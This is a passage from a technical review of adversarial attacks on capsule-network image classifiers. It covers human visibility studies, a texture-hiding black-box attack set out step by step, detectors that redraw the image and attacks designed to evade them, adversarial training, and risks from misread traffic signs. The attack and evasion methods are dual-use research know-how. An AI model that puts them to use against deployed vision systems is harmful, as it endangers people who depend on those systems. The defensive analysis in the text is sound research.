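In the largest of these visibility studies, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. At a budget of 8/255, about the same as Gu and colleagues', people recognised the perturbed images more than 80% of the time. They still recognised most of them at 4/255 but did poorly at 1/255.

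Changes that small may be enough for an attacker. With a budget of 1/255, the accuracy of an ordinary 50-layer residual network on these birds fell from 73.7% to 0.15%.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants looked at 50 images, half of them perturbed. They identified 27.4% of the perturbed images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

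Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed people examples of perturbed images, then showed them five versions of each bird to compare. The experiments also used different attacks and photographs. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a person who calls every image perturbed will detect every perturbed one. In the 2026 experiment, people judged the unaltered images less accurately at the smaller budget, so some of the 27.4% may be lucky guesses.

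The same 2026 paper shows that attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in visibility. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of two others. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to pick half, so these percentages rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice the changes.

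In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a study of networks that locate body parts, 36 people compared original and perturbed images side by side. They rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them, and 3 if the difference annoyed them. The average was below 2 for budgets of up to 8 levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32 levels. A budget of 8 levels thus seems to be near the limit of what people notice, and whether they notice a change of that size depends on the image and the attack.

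Attackers can exploit those details by hiding their changes in texture. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) altered the basic iterative method so that it changes each pixel according to the local entropy, which is high where nearby brightness values vary. They showed 35 people pairs of images, each pair for five seconds, and asked whether the two images were identical.

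People answered "identical" less than half of the time with the ordinary method and more than half of the time with the altered method, which still made the network choose the wrong class with at least 99% confidence. The hidden changes were still somewhat visible, because people answered "identical" even more often when the two images really were identical.

Attacks that alter only a small patch of an image can be made much harder to notice. *IAP* (2025) presents a method that takes visibility into account when placing and colouring the patch. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch attack.

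### Images made to fool a capsule network

Only one of the human studies discussed here used images made to attack a capsule network, and it did not test whether people could see the perturbation. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) asked people to name the digit in photographs of house numbers. Some images came from attacks on a capsule network with extra checks for adversarial inputs, and others came from attacks on a network with a convolutional layer in place of the capsule layer. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and five people labelled each image.

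For attacks made using a separately trained copy of the capsule network, people saw the attacker's intended digit in 69.7% of the images that fooled the network and passed its checks, compared with 14.3% for the convolutional network. Many of the perturbations against the capsule network had therefore changed what the image showed, and calling an altered 3 an 8 is hardly a mistake if people also see an 8.

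This result covers only a selected group of images. An attack may have had to draw something like the wrong digit to get past the checks, which an attack on an ordinary capsule network would not need to do. The effect was also weaker on CIFAR-10, where even a budget of 25/255 did not reliably make the photographs resemble the intended class, although it made them harder to recognise.

A digit can remain readable under obvious specks, so naming it correctly doesn't show that the specks are invisible. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a recognition test in which 349 people looked at original and altered MNIST digits. They named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when the distortion was below 14.29%, and 71% when it was above.

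A perturbation may also influence people without making them misread the image. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations aimed at neural networks also affect human judgements. Researchers disagree about whether people can predict how a network will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could do so reliably for several kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance under tighter controls on the choice of images and possible answers.

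Nobody in these studies judged whether the perturbations used against capsule networks were visible, so the best available evidence is a comparison of budgets. Gu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN, which many people might notice. But DeepCaps misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.005, or 1.3 levels, close to the budget at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly.

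Michels and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner results can be converted in the same way, assuming that their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $r$, spread evenly over $n$ pixel values, changes each value by $r/\sqrt{n}$. The averages for their capsule networks then correspond to about 17 levels on MNIST, 5 on Fashion-MNIST, 3 on SVHN and 1 on CIFAR-10. Their universal perturbation for MNIST, at over 100 levels, must have been plainly visible. The Carlini-Wagner attack actually changes some pixels much more than others, and a person might notice the ones it changes most.

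These comparisons are also rough because the images differ in size. The bird images were 224×224 pixels and the photographs in Sen and colleagues' experiment were 299×299, but most capsule experiments use images of 28×28 or 32×32. On a screen, such an image is either tiny or enlarged so much that every pixel becomes a visible block, and people's ability to spot a small change may be quite different.

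Testing directly whether people can see the changes would not be difficult. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a procedure in which participants view a series of real and adversarial images and rate how strongly each one seems to have been modified. The ratings give more information than yes-or-no answers, and attention checks identify participants who are not looking carefully. The same procedure would work for images made to fool a capsule network.

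### An attack designed to hide its changes

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, used an attack that takes into account how visible its changes are. They adapted it from a method that Luo and colleagues had developed for convolutional networks, and applied it to a three-layer capsule network that recognises German traffic signs. The attack is targeted and black-box, and it relies on the network's score for every class.

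The attack measures the visibility of a perturbation by its distance from the original image:

$$D=\sum_k\frac{|\delta_k|}{\mathrm{SD}_k}$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the change to pixel value $k$, and $\mathrm{SD}_k$ is the standard deviation of the values around it, which is small in smooth areas and large in textured ones. A change of 0.1 adds 2 to the distance where the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.4 where it is 0.25.

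The attack measures its progress by the gap between the target class and its strongest rival:

$$G=P(\text{target})-\max_{c\neq\text{target}}P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the network's score for class $c$. The gap starts negative, and the attack succeeds once it becomes positive. A larger positive gap makes the error more likely to survive later changes to the image, such as compression or resizing.

Each iteration has four steps.

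1. Select the 100 pixels with the highest standard deviation in each of the three colour channels.
2. Try brightening and darkening each of these values, and record how much each change would improve the gap.
3. Multiply the better of the two improvements by the standard deviation. The result is the value's priority.
4. Change the 20 values with the highest priority by a tenth of the largest pixel value in the image.

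The attack repeats these steps until the distance exceeds a limit. It favours changes that help fool the network and lie in textured areas. If it tries every selected value in both directions, it needs about 600 queries per iteration.

The individual changes are fairly large. If the brightest value in the image is 1, each step moves a value by 0.1, or about 25 levels. That is more than three times the limit Gu and colleagues used, but it affects at most 20 of the image's 3,072 values at a time. The attack relies on texture to hide these changes.

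### Results on two traffic signs

Marchisio and colleagues report the attack on two images, a "120 km/h" sign and a "Children crossing" sign. They compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks, a nine-layer VGGNet and a five-layer LeNet. On unaltered signs, VGGNet was 97.7% accurate and LeNet 91.3%. The table shows how many iterations it took for the distance to pass the limit and for the network to give the wrong answer.

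| Sign and target | Network | Distance limit | Limit passed | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h → Double curve | Capsule | 520 | 16 | 13 |
| 120 km/h → Beware of ice/snow | Capsule | 520 | 12 | Not by 12 |
| 120 km/h → 100 km/h | VGGNet | 520 | 3 | 9 |
| 120 km/h → 30 km/h | LeNet | 520 | 13 | 6 |
| Children crossing → 60 km/h | Capsule | 250 | 5 | 21 |
| Children crossing → Beware of ice/snow | VGGNet | 250 | 2 | Not by 2 |

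The attack fooled the capsule network within the limit in one of three attempts. On the "120 km/h" sign, "Double curve" became the top prediction after 13 iterations, at a distance of 434.20. The second target for that sign started with a lower score and was still not the top prediction after 12 iterations. On the "Children crossing" sign, the attack succeeded only long after passing the limit, and Marchisio and colleagues describe the perturbation as very noticeable. Neither attempt on VGGNet succeeded within the limit. LeNet misclassified the first sign after 6 iterations and had misclassified the second before any attack.

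Marchisio and colleagues conclude that the capsule network is more robust than LeNet and slightly less robust than VGGNet, but two images are far too few to establish this ranking. The attack's task also differed between networks, because the target was usually the class to which each network gave its second-highest score. For the first sign, the attack had to change VGGNet's prediction from one speed limit to another, but the capsule network's prediction from a speed limit to a double curve.

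The ranking also depends on how visibility is measured. On the "120 km/h" sign, VGGNet gave the wrong answer after 9 iterations and the capsule network after 13. Each iteration changes 20 values by the same amount, so VGGNet needed fewer changes. It counts as more robust only because the distance grew more than five times as fast, by at least 173 per iteration compared with about 33 for the capsule network. This could be because the changes that fooled VGGNet were in much smoother parts of the sign.

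The published description of the attack leaves some doubt about whether people can see the changes. It gives the area for the standard deviation as 32×32 pixels, which is the whole image. If that is right, the standard deviation would be almost the same for every pixel, and the attack could not favour textured areas. The printed formula for the distance also lacks the absolute value, so brightening one pixel could cancel out darkening another. The program may well do something more sensible, but the distances are hard to interpret without knowing what it does.

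The perturbation limits are the study's main weakness as evidence about visibility. Marchisio and colleagues define the limit as the largest total perturbation that the human eye tolerates, but they set it separately for each image, at 520 and 250, explaining that the distance grows differently in different images. They report no test with observers. A distance of 434 under a limit of 520 therefore shows that the attack met the study's own criterion, which may not match what people see.

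### Why are the capsule network's scores so low?

The capsule network recognised the "120 km/h" sign with a score of only 0.037, while "Double curve" scored 0.0297. For the "Children crossing" sign, the two highest scores were 0.042 and 0.0331. VGGNet gave the correct classes scores of 0.976 and 0.96, respectively. Marchisio and colleagues call the capsule network's narrow gaps a serious issue because a small change in the scores is enough to reverse the order of the top two classes.

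The way they computed the scores may be part of the reason. An easy way to turn the lengths of the output capsules into probabilities is to apply a softmax directly to them. But every length is below 1, so even if the correct capsule had a length of 1 and the other 42 had a length of 0, its score would be only

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+42\,e^0}\approx 0.061$$

The highest of the 43 scores can never be below 1/43, or about 0.023. If Marchisio and colleagues computed the scores this way, every top score must lie between 0.023 and 0.061, however certain the network is. They don't describe the calculation, so this is an inference from the numbers.

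*SeVuc*, the extended study by Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023), gives more numbers to check it against. The capsule network's top scores for a stop sign and six shifted, rotated or resized versions of it are all between 0.026 and 0.057. A score of 0.057 would require a length of at least 0.93, which is plausible given the margin loss's target of 0.9.

The study attributes the low scores to calibration, which is how closely a network's scores match its real chance of being right. The capsule network was badly calibrated, because it classified 97.6% of the test signs correctly but gave scores of a few percent. A softmax over the capsules' lengths would explain these low scores.

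On this reading, the gaps are less alarming than they look. The ratio of two softmax scores gives the difference between the capsule lengths. That difference would be about 0.22 for "120 km/h" and "Double curve" and 0.24 for the top two classes of the other sign. The network was trained to reach a difference of 0.8, so it was still less certain than it should have been. Softmax would also make the scores change little under attack, because near a score of 0.04, lengthening a capsule by 0.1 raises its score by only about 0.004.

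None of this affects which class the network predicts, because a softmax keeps the lengths in the same order. The capsule network did misread the "120 km/h" sign, but the size of its gaps can't be compared with the size of VGGNet's.

### Results on two photographs

*SeVuc* also reports an attack on two CIFAR-10 photographs, using the networks DeepCaps and ResNet20. Both networks were about 91.5% accurate on unaltered images. The first photograph showed a truck, and the attack aimed to make both networks label it "ship". DeepCaps gave the wrong answer after 6 of the 520 iterations allowed, and ResNet20 after 5.

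The second photograph showed a bird, and the limit on the distance was 450. When the distance passed this limit after 9 iterations, DeepCaps still classified the image as a bird, with a score of 0.524. It switched to "horse" only after 14 iterations, when the distance was far above the limit. ResNet20 switched to "deer" after 9 iterations, just as the distance reached 450.

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that DeepCaps is the more robust of the two. They base this on the two networks differing by one iteration on the truck and by five on the bird, where the targets were different. As with the traffic signs, they chose a limit for each image and do not report any test with human observers.

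They also suggest that capsule networks would become more robust if their predictions were more confident, and give DeepCaps as an example. But DeepCaps initially gave the bird a score of 0.847, and a softmax over ten lengths can't exceed about 0.23. If the traffic-sign scores did come from such a softmax, the DeepCaps scores were calculated differently, and their being higher would not be evidence that DeepCaps was more certain.

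## Can reconstruction checks or adversarial training stop the attacks?

Neither defence stops the attacks. Reconstruction checks catch many adversarial inputs, but far fewer when the attacker designs them to evade the checks. Adversarial training is more effective. On CIFAR-10, it raised a capsule network's robust accuracy from about 5% to 44%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by almost 18 percentage points. The capsule network was still no more robust than a convolutional network trained the same way.

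### Redrawing the image from the winning capsule

Sabour and colleagues added the decoder to their 2017 network to improve training, but it also offers a way to check the network's answer. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used it to detect adversarial inputs. The network first classifies the image $x$ as usual. The decoder then redraws the image from the longest output capsule, with all the others set to zero, and the detector measures how far the result is from the original:

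$$d(x)=\|r(\mathbf{v}_p)-x\|_2$$

Here $p$ is the predicted class and $r(\mathbf{v}_p)$ is the redrawn image. If the distance is above a threshold $\theta$, the detector flags the input image as adversarial.

A wrong class should give a poor redrawing because of how the decoder is trained. For MNIST it receives 160 numbers, 16 for each digit, and during training all but the correct digit's 16 are set to zero. The decoder therefore learns to use the position of those 16 numbers to determine which digit to draw, and their values to determine how it should look. Suppose an attacker alters a 9 so that the capsule for 1 becomes the longest. The decoder then receives numbers in the positions for a 1 and draws something like a 1, but the image still shows a 9. Frosst and colleagues give examples of this with a 6 and a 9.

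The distances can differ a lot. If the redrawing leaves out 40 white pixels from the loop of the 9, those pixels alone give a distance of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. A redrawing that is off by 0.1 at every one of the 784 pixels has a distance of only 2.8. (These numbers are invented.)

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) checked the basic assumption on unaltered MNIST digits. Redrawings from the correct capsule were much closer to the image than those from the other nine.

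The perturbation itself probably adds to the distance as well. The decoder has learned to draw clean digits from 16 numbers, so it can't reproduce hundreds of small, unrelated changes in the pixels. Qin and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, which allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 8.4. The detector may therefore catch some attacks because of the amount of noise in the image, regardless of which class the network chose.

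### The cost of false alarms

Both groups set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean images. They don't need adversarial inputs to choose this threshold, so the detector isn't tuned to a particular attack.

On MNIST, most of the clean digits that the detector flags would be ones the capsule network read correctly, because the network misread only 0.6% of clean test digits. The flags still have some use, since the detector caught about two thirds of the misread digits. Out of 10,000 clean digits, it would flag roughly 500, of which the network would have misread about 40 and read the other 460 correctly.

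False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images are adversarial and the detector catches all of them. If it also flags 5% of the clean images, or about 4,995, then 98% of its warnings will be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more adversarial images through. Frosst and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold according to how likely an attack is.

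The detector also reacts to ordinary image distortions. Qin and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits with fog, frost, blur and other distortions that hardly affect people's ability to read them. The capsule network misclassified 83.7% of the foggy digits and 70.6% of the frosty ones, and the detector flagged almost all of these errors. This is useful for rejecting unreliable answers, but a flag doesn't show whether an attack or an ordinary distortion caused the error.

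### Results when the attacker ignores the check

Qin and colleagues compared three networks with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images. One was a capsule network with the 2017 design, and the other two were convolutional networks with decoders. In the first convolutional network, the last hidden layer had a separate group of neurons for each class, and the decoder reconstructed the image from the group for the predicted class. In the second, the decoder used the whole layer.

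Their main measure was the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that both fool the network and pass the check. The table shows this rate for two untargeted white-box attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
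| Fashion-MNIST, projected gradient descent | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN, projected gradient descent | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

In the first row, projected gradient descent fooled the capsule network on 99% of the digits, and the detector flagged every one. The check was much weaker on colour photographs. Qin and colleagues explain that the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar such images look.

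According to the abstract, capsule networks always did better than convolutional ones, but the table contains two exceptions. The clearer one is projected gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST. The attack fooled the capsule network less often (87% compared with 100%), but the detector missed more than half of the successful attacks on it, compared with about a quarter of those on the convolutional network that redrew only the predicted class.

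The perfect score on MNIST may also depend on the large budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for small perturbations, and 19% of its images went undetected. When Gu and colleagues repeated the test using projected gradient descent with a smaller budget, 33.1% of the digits fooled the network undetected. As expected with a smaller budget, their attack succeeded less often overall, on 77.9% of the digits, but a smaller perturbation also adds less to the distance that the check measures.

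### When the attacker plans for the check

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that changes the network's answer and keeps the reconstruction error low. These two aims conflict, so the attack fools the network less often, but more of its images get past the check. In a 2019 experiment by Qin and colleagues, taking the detector into account lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on MNIST from 86% to 50.7% but raised the undetected rate from 0% to 33.7%.

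Gu and colleagues then combined this approach with their direct attack on the votes. The table shows the undetected rates of untargeted attacks that used projected gradient descent.

| Dataset | Qin and colleagues, capsule | Qin and colleagues, convolutional (predicted class only) | Gu and colleagues, capsule, output attack | Gu and colleagues, capsule, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
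| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the vote attack fooled the capsule network on 95.6% of the images and also passed the check on 86.1%, so the detector caught only about one in ten successful attacks. Gu and colleagues also tested the convolutional network that redraws only the predicted class. Its undetected rate was lower, at 81.2%, so the capsule network no longer had the advantage. On SVHN, the check was nearly useless for both kinds of network, even though Gu and colleagues used a budget of 0.047, less than half the 0.1 that Qin and colleagues allowed.

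The vote attack raised the undetected rate on all three datasets, so the detector is less effective than it appeared in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used attacks that targeted the output capsules through the routing loop, where the gradients are less reliable.

### Attacks that change what the image shows

An undetected rate counts an image as a failure of the defence even if the attack has visibly turned it into something else. Frosst and colleagues noticed that many images that got past their detector looked like the attacker's intended class. When they tried to make the capsule network classify other clothes as trousers, the successful images looked like trousers, and none of the attacks on shoes succeeded. The images that fooled their two convolutional networks did not look like trousers.

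Qin and colleagues found the same on SVHN. They created attacks meant to make the networks classify images as the digit 0, with a budget of 25/255, and randomly selected examples from those that succeeded and went undetected. Many of those made for the capsule network looked like a 0. On Fashion-MNIST, success against the capsule network depended strongly on how similar the two classes were, whereas attacks on the convolutional networks worked about equally well for most pairs of classes. The capsule network's pattern of failure is preferable because mistaking a shirt for a T-shirt is more understandable than mistaking a bag for a sweater.

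Qin and colleagues aimed for this effect in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. They call an attack "deflected" if it can succeed only by making the image look like the target class to people. Their network applies three checks and flags an image that fails any of them.

1. The distance between the image and the redrawing from the winning capsule must be below a threshold, as before.
2. The redrawing from the winning capsule must be closer to the image than the redrawings from all the other classes.
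3. When the network classifies its own redrawing, it must give the same class as for the original image.

Without a change in training, the third check alone flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so Qin and colleagues added a loss that penalises the network when it assigns the redrawing to a different class. They also added background capsules, which belong to no class and give the decoder information about the rest of the picture.

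On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, 28.9% of attacks designed for these checks fooled the network undetected. Two earlier detectors, which did not use capsules, missed about 98% of the attacks designed for them. But this comparison overstates how well the checks detect attacks, because the attack reached its chosen class on only 46.8% of the images, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier detectors. About 62% of the successful attacks got past all three checks, so the low undetected rate comes partly from the network being harder to steer towards a chosen class. An attack that failed to reach its chosen class may still have produced another wrong answer.

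Gu and colleagues attacked only the older detector with one check. Their vote attack would probably gain little against the newer network, at least on SVHN, where it uses one round of routing and so has no loop to bypass. A better test would need an attack that is better at evading the three checks.

The evidence partly supports the report of deflection on SVHN. In the human study described earlier, people saw the intended digit less often when the attacker had access to the network itself instead of a copy. Gu and colleagues also saw some house numbers turn into a 0 at a budget of 12/255, while large digits and digits with thin strokes were hard to change. They didn't ask people to label the Fashion-MNIST images, so some of the 86.1% may actually look like a different item of clothing. Most of them probably don't, since the convolutional network had a similar undetected rate and attacks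 on such networks rarely change images in this way.

Deflection was unreliable on CIFAR-10, and more complex photographs may be even harder. In their 2019 paper, Qin and colleagues question whether it makes sense to use one object's capsule to redraw a whole scene that contains many other things.

### How adversarial training works

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to reject bad inputs. Adversarial training changes the classifier. Standard training puts no penalty on a network whose answer changes when the pixels change slightly, and adversarial training adds one. It looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss low even for the worst perturbation within the budget:

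$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the $m$ training images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a short attack on each image and trains on the result, labelled with the correct class. As the weights change, old adversarial inputs stop fooling the network, so the program has to make new ones.

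Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues used eight steps of projected gradient descent for each image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and updating the weights needs one more of each, so training takes roughly nine times as long as it would without the attack. If the attack targets a capsule network's output capsules, all of these passes include the routing loop.

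### Adversarially trained capsule networks

Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18 and their capsule network in this way and attacked both with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. They also trained the capsule network on a mixture of output and vote attacks. In the table, "clean" means accuracy on unaltered images, and the other columns give robust accuracy.

| Dataset and training | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, attacked | Capsule, clean | Capsule, output attack | Capsule, vote attack |
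|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.18% | 0% | 92.8% | 17.30% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.45% | 43.91% | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with votes | – | – | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN, standard | 94.46% | 0.06% | 94.16% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 87.9% | 36.05% | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN, adversarial with votes | – | – | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

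Capsules gave no advantage under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the two networks became almost equally robust, but the capsule network was 4.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. On SVHN, it was slightly less accurate on clean images and clearly less robust.

Adversarial training also closed most of the gap between the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after standard training was 12.5 points lower when the attack targeted the votes instead of the output. After adversarial training, it was only 1.8 points lower. If gradient masking caused the original gap, most of the masking had disappeared.

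Adding vote attacks to the training closed some of the gap. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.1 points under the output attack but by only 0.5 under the vote attack, which is within the variation between runs. Testing only the output attack would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement. On SVHN, the gain was real against both attacks, but clean accuracy fell by another 2 points. Training on vote attacks alone did not work because, according to Gu and colleagues, these attacks cover only part of the network, so training can adjust the routing to get around them.

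Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training lowered the capsule network's accuracy on clean images by 17.8 points and raised its accuracy under the vote attack by 38.8 points. If mistakes on clean and attacked images are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when more than 31% of all images are attacked. That threshold is lower if mistakes on attacked images are more harmful.

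Marchisio and colleagues applied adversarial training to DeepCaps, with a budget of 0.03. The training improved accuracy under projected gradient descent on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They then tested the network with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they had not used in training. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation grew from 0.34 to 0.84 and the fooling rate fell from 100% to 96.6%. On traffic signs, the perturbation grew only from 1.16 to 1.44, and the fooling rate fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%.

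After adversarial training, the attack still succeeded almost every time, but on photographs it had to change the images about two and a half times as much. The real increase may be smaller or larger, because the attack stopped after very few steps. The attack also required a margin of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which may have been harder to reach because adversarial training often makes networks less confident. Marchisio and colleagues did not train a convolutional network the same way for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that capsules respond especially well to adversarial training.

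### Hybrid training for the stacked capsule autoencoder

In *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Dai and Xiong (2022) proposed a defence against their own attack on the stacked capsule autoencoder. It combines adversarial training with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network.

Distillation usually softens the outputs first, by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

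$$\tilde F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 4 gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The softened values give the student model more information about which wrong classes the teacher model rates as plausible, and they are easier to copy than a single correct label.

Dai and Xiong use the teacher mainly to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes. A network trained only on adversarial inputs may overfit them or learn their features badly, and the teacher's outputs counteract this. The defence does not change the network's structure or add computation when the network classifies an image.

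The defended network classified 82.14% of images correctly under the attack, which is a large improvement. But this attack works by weakening the object capsules that support the correct answer. An attacker could instead try to strengthen the capsules of a wrong class, and the defense may not work against that.

Dai and Xiong also list several defences for capsule networks with dynamic routing. Li and colleagues used adversarial training, and Peer and colleagues replaced the routing algorithm. Garg and colleagues combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. A small change in brightness often leaves this row unchanged. But the encoding has no useful gradient, so it can mask gradients, as routing seems to.

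### Formal guarantees and current standards

None of these defences comes with a formal guarantee, and Gu and colleagues leave that to future work.

Randomised smoothing, described earlier, would be the easiest way to get one. If the network gives the same class for a share $p$ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

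$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the guarantee extends to 0.32. To cover Gu and colleagues' $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, the network would have to agree with itself on 97.7% of copies with noise of 0.5, which is half the range from black to white. A capsule network would need training on very noisy images to manage that.

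Other methods calculate how much each number inside the network can change when the pixels vary within the budget. Routing would make this difficult because it multiplies each vote by a coupling coefficient that depends on the votes, so the possible ranges would widen with every round.

Without guarantees, the best way to compare networks is by their accuracy under strong attacks, and capsule networks are behind on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet18 from 2026 described earlier was about 50.5% accurate under AutoAttack, and the best Kolmogorov-Arnold network was about 54.6% accurate under projected gradient descent. Larger networks without capsules, trained on more images, have done better.

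Much of this difference comes from training. Gu and colleagues' own ResNet18 kept only 43.91% accuracy, almost 7 points less than the 2026 version of the same network, and their capsule network kept 43.65%. Better training might therefore help a capsule network about as much as it helped ResNet18. But Gu and colleagues measured the 43.65% under projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack would probably lower it.

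## What could such an error do in a car or another machine that acts on what it sees?

A misread traffic sign could make an automated car speed, brake for no reason or miss a stop. But the car normally sees the same sign many times and may compare the reading with a map, so a single misclassified image needn't affect how it drives. Printed patterns have fooled the sign recognition of several production cars, though people could see those patterns. None of the cars has been reported to use a capsule network.

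### Why use capsules in such machines?

Cyber-physical systems, such as automated cars, drones and factory robots, use software to sense and control physical equipment. In *SeVuc*, Marchisio and colleagues consider capsule networks suitable for these systems because the networks preserve the arrangement of parts and might need less training data. Arrangement matters on the road because the signs for "turn left" and "turn right" have the same parts in different positions.

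*SeVuc* doesn't test whether capsule networks need less data. It trained its capsule network for traffic signs on a full training set of 34,799 images and didn't repeat the training with fewer.

Marchisio and colleagues also point out that their capsule network is about as accurate as VGGNet but much smaller, which would help in a car or drone with limited memory. Only some capsule networks have this size advantage. In *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration*, Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues (2021) used a capsule network with 8.2 million parameters to read handwritten digits. LeNet had 1.25 million and a small VGGNet had 1.7 million, and all three were at least 99% accurate. Parameter counts also don't include the computation that routing requires.

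All the capsule experiments described so far used public image collections, and none ran a capsule network in a vehicle or robot. Car makers rarely disclose which networks they use, so one of them could be using capsules, but this report has no public evidence of that.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h, and an attacker wants the car to read the sign as 80. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second records the sign about 86 times over the last 40 metres. The camera's electronics adjust the brightness and colour of each picture and may compress it, which can weaken or remove a small perturbation.

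Next, a detector has to find the sign in the picture. The capsule experiments on GTSRB skip this step because each image already shows a single sign close up. In a car, the detector might crop the sign slightly differently in each picture, which could shift the attacker's changes to different input pixels and make the attack fail. If the detector misses the sign, the attacker can't make the car read a false speed limit, but the car doesn't read the correct one either.

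A capsule network would do the next step, classification. If it reads 80 and no check inside the classifier rejects the answer, the error passes to the tracker, which links sightings of the same sign across successive pictures. A tracker that waits for several matching readings will discard an occasional error, but it won't help if the attack causes the same error in every picture.

Waiting for readings to agree can also make a system miss signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, a 2026 study, describes a system that combines readings from several pictures. In a test with 39 speed-limit signs at roadworks and no attack, the system never reported a wrong speed, but it found only 53.85% of the signs. Readings were unstable in heavy fog and in rain at night. The system still recognised at least one sign in nine of the ten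 drives, because the same limit often appeared more than once.

The planner could then compare the reading of 80 with the limit stored in a map, or reject a limit that makes no sense on that kind of road. These checks would probably catch a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, but not necessarily a 100 km/h limit where the real one is 120. The map may also be wrong, particularly at roadworks, where there is good reason to trust the sign. Radar can't read the number, but it can detect a slower car ahead and prevent a collision even if the planner has chosen too high a speed.

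The effect of misreading a speed limit sign depends on how much control the software has. In many cars, it only displays the limit, and a driver who has seen the sign can ignore the display. If the software sets the speed, the driver has to notice the mistake and intervene. A limit that is too high could lead to speeding, and one that is much too low could cause sudden braking.

Other machines may have fewer chances to catch the error. A robot arm that photographs each object once and immediately sorts it has no later pictures to compare, and usually no map or driver. But a sorting error may only put an object in the wrong box.

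### Errors that never reach the brakes

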